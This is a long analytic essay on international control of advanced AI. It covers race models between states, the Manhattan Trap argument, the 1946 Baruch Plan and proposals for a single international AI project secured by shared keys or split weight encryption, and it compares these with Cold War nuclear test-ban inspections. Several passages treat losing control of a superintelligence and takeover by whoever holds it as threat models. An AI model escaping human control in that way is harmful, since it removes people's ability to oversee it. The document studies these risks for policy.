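Part of this monitoring now looks easier than they expected, because developers train the leading systems on clusters that are hard to hide. That may not last. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks) on widely available hardware.

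Shulman and Armstrong suggested that if early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers could use them to enforce safety rules and take the later steps in AI development slowly. The other states would be submitting to the winners of the first stage of the race more than agreeing with rivals, and this prospect gives every state a reason to try to win that stage. Shulman and Armstrong also warned that a national monopoly could become permanent, possibly as a totalitarian state.

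### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the conflict between speed and safety with a small mathematical model. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of c − s builds the first AI. The AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

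A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, which is then roughly what it can expect to receive. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as

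s − d ≤ s(1 − e), that is, as long as s ≤ d/e.

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the other team to overtake, so its safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster drops to 50 per cent. With enmity still at 1, the leader would need a lead of 0.5 to reduce the risk by the same amount.

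More surprisingly, the risk tends to rise as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams with enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows even its own capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. Adding teams usually raises the risk too. With five teams, the chance is 60 per cent if they know no capabilities and 67 per cent if they know all of them. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut corners on safety to stay ahead, while a team that knows nothing has less reason to think that doing so will decide the race.

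This complicates the case for inspection, because inspectors who confirm that neither side is racing may also reveal that two laboratories are almost equally advanced, which would leave both sides in more danger if the agreement collapsed. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy also makes trust harder to build. They recommend sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging projects, which would reduce either enmity or the number of teams. A merged project is the closest thing in the model to a joint arrangement between states.

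The model leaves out most of what governments would negotiate about. Teams can't decline to race, inspect each other, punish cheating or attack a rival's project. They also choose their safety level only once. In an online discussion of the paper, *AI arms race*, one reader objected that a laboratory might become much more careful if its leaders came to think their work was dangerous. Another noted that nothing in the model is specific to AI and that it would fit bioengineering equally well. Capability has no real-world unit, so the 80 per cent figure shows how the terms interact and isn't a forecast. The most important omission here is the possibility of a disaster that is worse for a team than losing to its most hated rival.

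### When holding back pays

In later models, states can choose restraint. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND Corporation, 2025) describes two countries that each choose between a cautious and an accelerated programme. The first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the shared risk of catastrophe. If only one accelerates, the cautious country comes first with probability x, which is below one half.

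A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 2. If c is 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If c is 3, each prefers caution as long as the other is cautious too, as in the Stag Hunt. Mutual acceleration remains stable however large c is, because both countries lose c once either accelerates, and the other can't avoid that loss by holding back.

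In the version of Abraham and colleagues' model where countries choose repeatedly, restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round, provided that mutual caution leaves countries better off than mutual acceleration in the meantime. Each country can then threaten to punish cheating later. That threat weakens as AGI gets closer, which is a reason to negotiate early.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead models the danger as depending on the precautions of whichever state wins. A state that pauses at least makes its own victory safe, whereas victory by a state that races carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The payoff is 1 for a safe win, 0 for a safe loss in a winner-takes-all race, and −C for a catastrophe, where C can be much greater than 1.

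Their formulas give the following results for a winner-takes-all race at the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty they illustrate.

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Evenly matched states | One state ahead, with an 88 per cent chance of winning if both act alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | The leader pauses and the other races |
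| 5 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

The mixed outcome, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion, is difficult for arms control to prevent. The leader is likely to win anyway and would rather do so safely. The trailing state can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the leader pauses, and it considers the gamble worthwhile given how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be. Inspection would only confirm what the leader already suspects. To change the trailing state's choice, an agreement would have to include penalties or rewards, or persuade that state that a catastrophe would be worse than it supposes.

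Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the potential harm from a catastrophe as great. They have fairly good evidence of public concern, including a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Their evidence about governments is weaker because it consists mainly of summits, declarations and safety institutes from 2023 and 2024. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's more recent view: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Two of Roussel's co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

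### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence would be self-defeating. They assume, as those who want to race do, that the first state to have it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. They give three reasons. Rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Any system able to overwhelm a great power's armed forces would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and the rapid jump in ability that makes a lead decisive would leave them little time to develop controls. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own government, which would defeat the aim of protecting democracy.

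Espionage makes the problem worse. If rivals can steal the leader's research, the leader may have no lead to use, but if the leader prevents the theft, rivals have more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, their name for the Stag Hunt. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2 and the one it leaves behind gets 0. (The printed table swaps these last two payoffs, which contradicts the accompanying argument.) If q is the probability that the other state will hold back, restraint is the better choice when

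10q ≥ 2q + (1 − q), that is, when q ≥ 1/9.

A state needs only about 11 per cent confidence in its rival, so even poor verification would be enough. This result depends heavily on the payoff a state expects from racing alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, the state would need 50 per cent confidence. If it were 12, no amount of confidence would be enough, and the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma again.

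Another of their examples shows how a rational state might still race. In it, American officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that they will lose control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they do not. They consider the two outcomes equally bad, so they go ahead. An agreement would change their decision only if it cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 per cent, so the quality of verification matters more than the first example suggests.

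On verification, Katzke and Futerman share Vaynman and Volpe's doubts about controlling AI in general, but they think a superintelligence project would be large enough to stand out and could be kept separate from the rest of the economy. This is doubtful as long as companies use the largest clusters to train the general-purpose models they sell and each new model might be a step towards superintelligence.

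### Whether uncertainty helps

Drexler, whose earlier work on assemblers influenced Gubrud, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone knows what a lead would bring. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (Drexler 2025) argues that no state can be confident of winning. Researchers keep finding new methods that upset forecasts based on computing power. Military technologies often perform unexpectedly in war. Governments can't be sure what their rivals know. Chinese hackers, for instance, had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before they were discovered in 2023.

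For Drexler, this uncertainty is partly a safeguard. If it became clear that one side was about to win, the other might take extreme measures to avoid defeat. He is more confident about the long run. He expects AI to provide tools for selective, verifiable transparency before it allows countries to mass-produce new kinds of weapons. States could therefore start now with low-risk cooperation on safety standards and verification methods, even while they compete, and turn to defensive weapons later. The plan depends on the transparency tools coming first. Drexler thinks they still would if progress were very fast, but states would have little time to negotiate.

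The model by Roussel and colleagues partly supports Drexler. If its uncertainty term is doubled, evenly matched states can agree to pause once the harm from a catastrophe reaches about 0.8, rather than about 1.6. Luck then plays a larger part in who wins, so cutting corners improves a state's chances less.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view in the volume from RAND and Perry World House. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when states are unsure of each other's abilities and intentions and may miscalculate. On this view, a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, another contributor, replies that speed itself is the danger, because competitors under pressure neglect safety and security.

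Drexler and Kreps may both be right, because there are two kinds of doubt involved. States are more likely to race if they don't know what their rivals are doing, but doubt about who would win discourages them. An ideal inspection system would show what rivals are doing without making the winner easier to predict. In practice, an inspector who learns enough to rule out a secret project will probably also learn how advanced the permitted ones are.

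### Whether a lead would be decisive

All these arguments depend on how much advantage a lead in AI would give a state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any single advance would let one state dominate the rest. On an illustrative scale, a state with AI at level 30 might defeat a rival at level 15, but not one at level 29. Military strength also depends on having large numbers of weapons, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

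A wide lead would be hard to keep. Followers can train their own models on a leader's outputs or steal the leader's model. On a five-level security scale, people generally put AI companies at level two or three, while only level five would stop a determined operation by a well-resourced state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that a lead could still grow quickly if AI kept finding better training methods without soon hitting diminishing returns. Rendall and colleagues, writing a year later, think the early stages of this feedback loop are arguably visible in the use of AI coding agents.

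In the RAND and Perry World House volume, James Fearon argues that even a large lead in AI would not end nuclear deterrence. A disarming strike would have to work the first time, and the attacker could not practise on the real target. The defender could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, use decoys or choose its moves by tossing a coin. If missile defences became very good, the defender could smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities. Fearon accepts that nobody can say what superintelligence could do, and prefers to ask what it could not do. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat may be hard to imagine and still be likely.

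Fearon's argument is persuasive for AI that resembles today's systems, but it may not reassure governments. Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that stability depends on what leaders believe, and a state might attack because it wrongly fears losing its deterrent.

If a lead in AI would be decisive, states have more to gain from an agreement but are more tempted to cheat on it. If it would not be decisive, states could survive coming second, so they have less reason to race and less reason to accept unusually intrusive inspection. The risk of accidents is the sounder basis for an agreement because it does not depend on whether a lead is decisive.

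### Whether the leader should stop

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, accepts that superintelligence would be decisive and dangerous, and concludes that the United States should race. As Rendall and colleagues describe his argument, a comfortable lead would let the country use some of its extra time for safety at the critical moment, then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength.

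*Racing to the Precipice* partly supports this, since a larger d means a safer leader. But d shrinks if a rival responds by speeding up, and the leader must be willing to use its advantage for safety. Rendall and colleagues see little sign of that willingness in the Trump administration, which has announced that it is pursuing "global AI dominance". They also doubt that Beijing would wait for the United States to finish and then accept its terms.

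Rendall and colleagues question whether China is racing. They find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they warn that American talk of a race could provoke one. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has pointed to contrary evidence from Alibaba, whose chief executive has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Although this is a company's plan and not a state programme, an American official could reasonably hesitate to rely on that distinction.

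The leader might instead reward the trailing state for restraint. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the trailing state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The trailing state can resume racing if the leader breaks its word, so the pact can work even when the leader could not credibly promise a simple payment. When the rewards of winning are high, however, such a pact prevents a race only if the gap between the two states is neither too large nor too small.

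## The Baruch Plan and international ownership of dangerous technology

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed the Baruch Plan. It offered to give up its bombs and place its plants and knowledge under an international authority if every other country gave up the right to build bombs. No great power has proposed giving up more sovereignty over a weapon. The authority would own the dangerous technology, so inspection would play only a supporting role. Some researchers think states should consider the same arrangement for AI.

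### Why inspection was not enough

The plan grew out of *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, chaired the committee that commissioned it. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public electricity agency, led the five consultants who wrote it. Of the other four, Robert Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and three were company executives. The consultants began by trying to design an inspection system and concluded unanimously that inspection could not be the main safeguard.

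Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* starts from the overlap between peaceful and military nuclear work. Many proposals of the period did the same, as Zaidi and Dafoe note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). The same mines, separation plants and reactors could supply a power station or a bomb. If a treaty banned bombs but let nations keep the plants, inspectors would have to work out what each nation intended.

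Inspection would take a great many people. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, which separates the kind of uranium used in bombs. The inspectors would have to check people as well as meters and accounts, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. They would also have to know about new processes in order to look for them, but the consultants doubted that able people would want such dreary jobs. The consultants also thought Americans would resent foreign officials prying into their industry as much as anyone else would.

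Rivalry between governments made these problems worse. A government that suspected another of cheating would have a reason to start its own secret work, and every inspection would cast public doubt on the host's good faith.

### Making the activity itself illegal

Barnard and colleagues therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, separation plants and plutonium reactors, and do all research on atomic explosives. Governments and companies could do safer work under licence, such as making medical tracers or running small research reactors. They could also run power stations on fuel that the authority had "denatured", or altered to make it hard to use in a bomb. Each kilowatt from these stations would require about one kilowatt from the authority's own reactors, so roughly half of all atomic power would remain under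 international control.

This made inspection much simpler. Inspectors would have to trace where the ore goes if countries could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, but if only the authority may mine it, any other mine is a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The consultants called the opening of such a mine a "red light". A secret bomb programme would need so many illegal steps that they thought no country could hide the whole effort. The authority would also do its own research, so its staff would recognise new methods, and its engineers could learn a lot about licensed reactors while visiting to give advice.

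Some intrusive verification remained. The authority's geologists would need a permanent right to resurvey any region in the light of new knowledge. If the authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which might then ask the government to let the authority in. This is a milder form of challenge inspection than the Chemical Weapons Convention's, because an outside body has to judge the evidence first.

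The authority could not have defended its plants against the country they stood in, and any United Nations guard would have been a token. It would have relied instead on spreading plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have similar ones within reach. This would not have prevented breakout, but it would have made it less rewarding. It also met one of the consultants' own tests for any plan, that a country such as the United States should still be relatively secure if the plan collapsed.

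### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman refused to give up the bomb without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build one, and trusted Baruch to defend American interests.

Baruch's speech of 14 June, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the authority that Acheson and Lilienthal had proposed and most of its powers. His main addition was a set of penalties, fixed in advance, for five offences: having an atomic bomb, having or separating material fit for one, seizing the authority's property, interfering with its work, and running dangerous projects without a licence. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes the punishment as automatic and as going well beyond the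 Acheson-Lilienthal report, which had concentrated on giving other countries enough warning to act.

Under the United Nations Charter, each of the five great powers could veto penalties, including penalties against itself. Baruch insisted on removing the veto for atomic violations because a long debate would use up the warning time. A country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Treaty terms quoted in a parliamentary paper at the National Library of New Zealand went further and barred governments from using a veto to obstruct the authority's everyday control and inspection.

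The plan would have come into force in stages. The American delegation would first release enough information for others to understand the proposal. After countries had ratified a charter, the authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control. It would then take over production plants and build new ones in other countries, with the United States supplying technical knowledge as each stage required it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when the controls were working and the punishments were in place.

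Acheson's committee judged that the first disclosures could shorten a five-year bomb programme by as much as a year, but only in a country that already had the industry, scientists and raw materials for one.

### The Soviet counterproposal and the vote

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko presented a *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (United Nations, 1946). According to the cable *Australian Delegation United Nations to Department of External Affairs*, its main terms were that states would promise not to use, make or keep atomic weapons, and would destroy existing stocks within three months.

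| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| What comes first | International control, starting with raw materials | A ban on atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Given up once controls and punishments work | Destroyed within three months |
| Dangerous plants | Owned or managed by the authority | Left in national hands |
| Punishment | No veto | Security Council decides, with the veto |

According to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation between nations could guarantee control. In *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (1946), Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, called the Soviet proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" and thought it was meant to obscure the question of inspection. He suggested offering to discuss controls on all weapons to bring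 the argument back to inspection.

Neither side changed its position over the next six months. According to an American chronology published by ICAAD, the commission approved the essentials of the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union abstaining. The Soviet government objected that the plan did not prohibit the bomb, though its real objection was to the timing of a prohibition. A text that Gromyko sent to Moscow on 19 December, now in the Wilson Center's digital archive, treats an agreement outlawing atomic weapons as an essential part of the control system. The vote was not binding, and without Soviet consent the plan had failed by early 1947.

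### Why the plan failed

OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, mentions the Soviet refusal to give up the veto. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that some delegates had warmly applauded Baruch's speech but had already privately called the clause removing the veto "unrealistic". The Soviet Union had good reason to keep its veto in a body where it could lose by ten votes to none. But dropping the clause would probably not have saved the plan, since Soviet leaders would still have had to accept foreign ownership of their uranium mines and foreign surveyors on their territory. The clause was also worth less to Washington than Baruch implied, because punishing a great power would have risked war whether or not it had a veto.

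The order of the stages was a more serious obstacle. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the American position as agreement on control before any reductions, and the Soviet one as a ban before any meaningful negotiation. Each order left one side exposed if the other stopped halfway. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that the Soviet Union would gain 10 from the completed plan. If the plan collapsed after the early stages, it would lose 20, because it would have revealed its uranium deposits and halted its own programme while the United States still had bombs. If c is the probability that the United States would finish the process, accepting is worthwhile when

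10c ≥ 20(1 − c), that is, when c ≥ 2/3.

Few Soviet officials are likely to have had that much confidence in Washington. Gromyko's proposed sequence would only have shifted the risk to the United States, which would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether other countries were building them. Smaller steps on both sides might have helped. If the Soviet Union stood to lose 2 instead of 20 from a collapse, it would have needed only 1/6 confidence in Washington. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had left much of the timetable open to negotiation for similar reasons, but the two governments never seriously negotiated it.

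The third explanation is that Stalin wanted a bomb and would have refused any plan that denied him one. The Soviet Union continued its crash bomb programme throughout the talks. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. This is the strongest evidence that better terms would also have failed, but it is not conclusive, because nobody offered Stalin terms under which the United States gave up its bombs early.

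Espionage gave the Soviet Union less reason to accept the Baruch Plan. American knowledge was one of the main things the plan offered other countries, and the Soviet Union was already getting some of it from spies. According to the Wilson Center, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, drew up requests for technical information and assessed what Klaus Fuchs and other spies supplied. Moscow still had something to gain from an agreement, though, because espionage could not remove the American bombs.

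American politics limited what Baruch could offer. The army was demobilising quickly, and officials who feared Soviet troops in Europe were relying on the bomb to deter them. Any treaty would have needed approval from two-thirds of the Senate, and in August 1946 Truman signed a law that stopped officials from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain. Truman also had little reason to give up the American nuclear monopoly early, because he expected it to last. He insisted that the Soviets would "never" build a bomb, although Oppenheimer argued that they soon would, as Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager recount in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024).

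The Baruch Plan probably failed mostly because of the order of its stages and the Soviet Union's determination to build its own bomb. The two causes are hard to separate, because a plan that left the American bombs in place for years gave Stalin a good reason to want his own.

### Three ways to control advanced AI

Emery-Xu and colleagues revisit international ownership after comparing it with two less drastic arrangements. They focus on AI powerful enough to change the military balance, and they doubt that professional codes or national regulations could restrain governments competing for it.

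| Arrangement | What the great powers accept | What needs monitoring | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation | They keep advanced AI, agree rules for its use and stop it spreading | Movement of chips and other inputs between countries | They can go on racing each other |
| Verified restrictions | Limits on their own development | How each country uses its compute | Inspection may be too intrusive or too unreliable |
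| International monopoly | One body develops the most advanced AI | Whether anyone else has the means to do so | Somebody may capture the body |

Non-proliferation has the best record. It lets the leading states keep their advantages, and cheating matters less because a tenth nuclear power changes the balance far less than the first did. It works well if the danger levels off, as it did for the superpowers once each could retaliate and an extra warhead added little. But if each advance in AI makes the next one more tempting, the leading states will keep taking risks. A fourth possibility is that one country or company gets so far ahead that it controls the technology without anyone else's agreement.

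Verified restrictions address competition among the participating states, but Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that, besides being hard to inspect, a cap holds back the leader and lets others catch up, which could leave several states just short of a decisive advance. *Racing to the Precipice* found that rivals take the most risks with safety when they are close. Caps are also hard to introduce once one state has a large lead to lose.

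A monopoly needs less monitoring because, as the Acheson-Lilienthal report argued in 1946, inspectors only have to find a forbidden facility, not determine how it is being used. For example, satellites might be able to find every large computing cluster in the world but not tell what each one is doing. If countries may run 50 clusters below some limit on training, inspectors have to look inside all 50 and will learn secrets at each one. If only the international body may have such clusters, a sighting anywhere else proves a violation. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the monopoly provides the required transparency with much less damage to security.

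An international monopoly would expose fewer of a state's secrets to inspectors than a cap would, but it would leave the state much less freedom to act on its own. Under a cap, a government admits inspectors but keeps its data centres, its researchers and its ability to resume development if the agreement breaks down. Under a monopoly, it gives those up and depends on a foreign-run body for a technology that its economy and armed forces may need.

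The comparison with uranium has limits. Few places have rich deposits of uranium, and in 1946 few people had any use for it. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) points out that AI chips and open-source models are already widely distributed and easy to conceal. Ferguson is writing mainly about weapons such as drones, which need far less compute than training a leading model. But a monopoly would face a similar problem as algorithms improved, because the body running it would have to ban ever smaller clusters, and eventually ordinary ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that if modest AI systems can help terrorists make biological weapons, the world would need broad monitoring as well as a monopoly.

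### Whether great powers give up weapons they need

Emery-Xu and colleagues turn to a monopoly partly because they find no clear historical case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready military substitute. They examine three apparent exceptions.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned weapons that could harm the side using them and that British analysts thought added almost nothing to the deterrent effect of hydrogen bombs. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit after the superpowers had largely lost interest in putting them there. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences that did not yet work well, and the United States withdrew when such defences began to look practical.

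The Soviet Union secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a large scale, which suggests that some Soviet officials did not regard nuclear weapons as an adequate substitute for biological ones. This violation is better evidence that great powers break unverified promises than that they only promise to give up weapons they do not need.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a harder test of the claim, because the leading navies agreed to scrap some battleships and stop building others when battleships were the main measure of naval power. A defender of the claim can reply that cruisers, submarines and aircraft did some of the same jobs, and that navies soon competed in building cruisers. But by that standard almost every weapon has a substitute, which makes the claim very difficult to disprove. The treaty also limited numbers of a familiar weapon, whereas an AI agreement would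 have to stop states from developing something new.

A related claim, that great powers have never accepted truly invasive monitoring, is weaker because the paper's own list of treaties includes the INF Treaty and its inspections. The paper lists two later treaties on long-range weapons, START I and New START, as relying on national technical means alone, although both allowed the parties to carry out inspections on each other's territory.

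How much the substitute matters for AI depends on what an agreement covers. A state that gave up superintelligence could keep less capable AI and its nuclear weapons, which James Fearon expects will still deter attack. A state that gave up all advanced AI would have much less to fall back on. The historical record is therefore better evidence for narrow restrictions than for broad ones. It gives no reason to prefer a monopoly to either kind of restriction, since the only attempt to create a monopoly by agreement failed in 1946.

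### Proposals for a single AI project

The proposals differ mainly in whether they would forbid competitors. The best-known model is CERN, the European physics laboratory, where each member state has one vote on the governing council. CERN publishes its results and has no power to stop others from building accelerators. A similar "CERN for AI" would pool money and researchers, but it would become a monopoly only if its members also banned rival projects.

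Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed such a ban in *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023). Their consortium would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. The member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else and share the benefits among themselves. Companies could keep developing narrower systems. The proposal does not address whether governments could be persuaded to agree.

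MacAskill and Hadshar suggested a more commercial model in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States and its partners founded Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites. Votes depended on investment, and the American share started at about 61 per cent. The United States would find this arrangement much easier to accept than one vote per country, but China would not. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat for most of the Cold War. An American-led project would therefore resemble the allied AI programmes discussed later more than a settlement between rivals.

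Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States and the European Union might together get so far ahead that other great powers would stop trying to compete. That looks less likely than it did in 2024, because Ferguson judges that China's AI industry is approaching parity with America's.

To give rivals equal control, researchers are exploring whether a training run could require digital keys from several governments, much as launching a nuclear weapon often requires two people. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the United States and China would more readily give each other a key to a third party's computers than to their own. Each government could then veto new systems. Baruch had tried to remove the veto because it could protect a violator, but here it would support restraint, because a government could stop a dangerous run by withholding its key.

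Keys to training do not determine who holds the finished model, and Emery-Xu and colleagues leave that question open. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, can run the model on suitable chips. If one host country kept the weights, the other members would have to trust it, but if every member had a copy, any of them could leave with the complete technology.

The members could instead encrypt the weights and divide the key. If any three of five members could unlock the model together, one or two who left could not use it, and the rest could carry on. If unlocking needed all five, each would have a veto, and a single departure would shut everyone out. Either way, the computer running the model has to decrypt the weights, so the members would still need to guard against the country hosting it.

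Leaving an AI monopoly would be a much bigger step than leaving a shared laboratory. Spain withdrew from CERN in 1969 and rejoined in 1983, and its absence harmed nobody's security. A state that left an AI monopoly would take home researchers who knew its methods, and might seize any data centre on its territory. Neither *Multinational AGI Consortium* nor Emery-Xu and colleagues give a detailed procedure for withdrawal. The 1946 plan would have distributed facilities among countries so that none gained much by seizing its share. Distributing AI facilities in the same way would give every member the means of breakout, and a small head start could matter far more than it would have with reactors.

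### Concentrated power and the replies

An international body with the world's only advanced AI could abuse it, or a group of states could take control of the body and exclude everyone else. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect poorer countries in particular to hesitate before trusting richer ones with so much power. Shulman and Armstrong had the same worry about a national monopoly. International ownership reduces the risk that one government will dominate from the start, but it also removes the rival projects that might have checked abuse.

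One reply is that the body would have no armed forces. An international scientific agency that knew how to make nuclear warheads would still have no missiles to deliver them, and Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that an AI monopoly might likewise lack the physical means to dominate the world. This is less reassuring for AI, because AI can act through computer networks and might help whoever controls it acquire weapons.

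Shared keys are a better safeguard, provided that the governments holding them do not collude. Emery-Xu and colleagues add a cruder one, in which the members put the data centres where any major power could destroy them with conventional weapons if the body got out of hand. The 1946 plan did the opposite, spreading the plants around to survive a collapse. Making the data centres vulnerable would also let any major power end the project simply because it disliked the body's decisions. And an attack would not destroy a copy of the weights that someone had already taken elsewhere.

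## Nuclear, chemical and biological inspections on foreign territory

After the Baruch Plan failed, weapons and uranium plants stayed under national control, and governments that wanted to limit them had to negotiate inspections. In 1963 the Soviet Union and the United States could not agree on whether foreign teams should make three or seven visits a year. By 1988, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and checked what left it. Better instruments helped make this possible, but what each side wanted from an agreement probably mattered more.

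### Three visits or seven

The two numbers came at the end of several years of negotiations over a ban on all nuclear tests. According to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year in August 1960, when the United States was suggesting 20. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, complaining that the West only wanted to send "NATO spies". In December 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev told President Kennedy that he would accept two or three.

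Khrushchev seems to have thought he was matching an American offer, because he believed an American ambassador, Arthur Dean, had mentioned two to four inspections. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the only number Dean had named was eight to ten, already a cut from twelve to twenty. Kennedy offered any reasonable precaution against inspectors spying on the way to a site. Khrushchev answered that inspection was unnecessary and that he had accepted a small quota only for the sake of agreement.

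American officials did not agree on the number of inspections either. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the File* (1963), the CIA director, John McCone, records a talk with William Foster, who ran the US disarmament agency. Foster expected 40 or 50 tremors a year in the Soviet Union that seismologists could not identify, and thought intelligence might explain as many as half of them. Official policy called for ten inspections, but Foster would have settled for six. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963), which covers a White House meeting twelve days later, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, puts the number of suspicious events at about 60. McNamara thought six, or eight to ten, inspections would be enough to rule out a significant test. That month the United States lowered its demand to seven.

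A rough calculation shows how much the four extra visits would raise the chance of inspecting a secret test. Foster and McCone discussed a new American fusion device that would need six or eight tests to become even a limited weapon. If six of the year's suspicious events are secret tests and inspectors choose at random which events to visit, the chance that they visit at least one test is as follows.

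| | Three visits | Seven visits |
|---|---|---|
| 60 suspicious events | 28 per cent | 54 per cent |
| 30 events, after intelligence has explained the rest | 50 per cent | 83 per cent |

Good intelligence would have improved the odds about as much as the four extra visits. Inspectors would also have done better than chance, because a tremor stands out in a region without earthquakes. But General Maxwell Taylor doubted that inspectors could find the right spot and reach a conclusion once they arrived.

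In July 1963, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Khrushchev told the American and British negotiators that he would permit no inspections. They settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which both sides could check without inspectors. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, thought Khrushchev wanted the treaty mainly to isolate China.

### Who decides what is adequate

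The Eisenhower administration had refused an inspection quota based on "a purely political decision". According to a document that ICAAD has published, the number had to rest on scientific facts and detection capabilities. Yet the American figure fell from 20 to seven in under three years. Better seismology explains part of the fall, but not why Foster would have accepted six when official policy was ten.

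*The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (Gallagher, 1990) treats how much verification is enough as a political problem in its own right. On this account, governments agree on inspections when the people who matter at home and abroad want a treaty and think that workable verification will not burden them too much. Opponents can block a treaty by exaggerating real technical difficulties.

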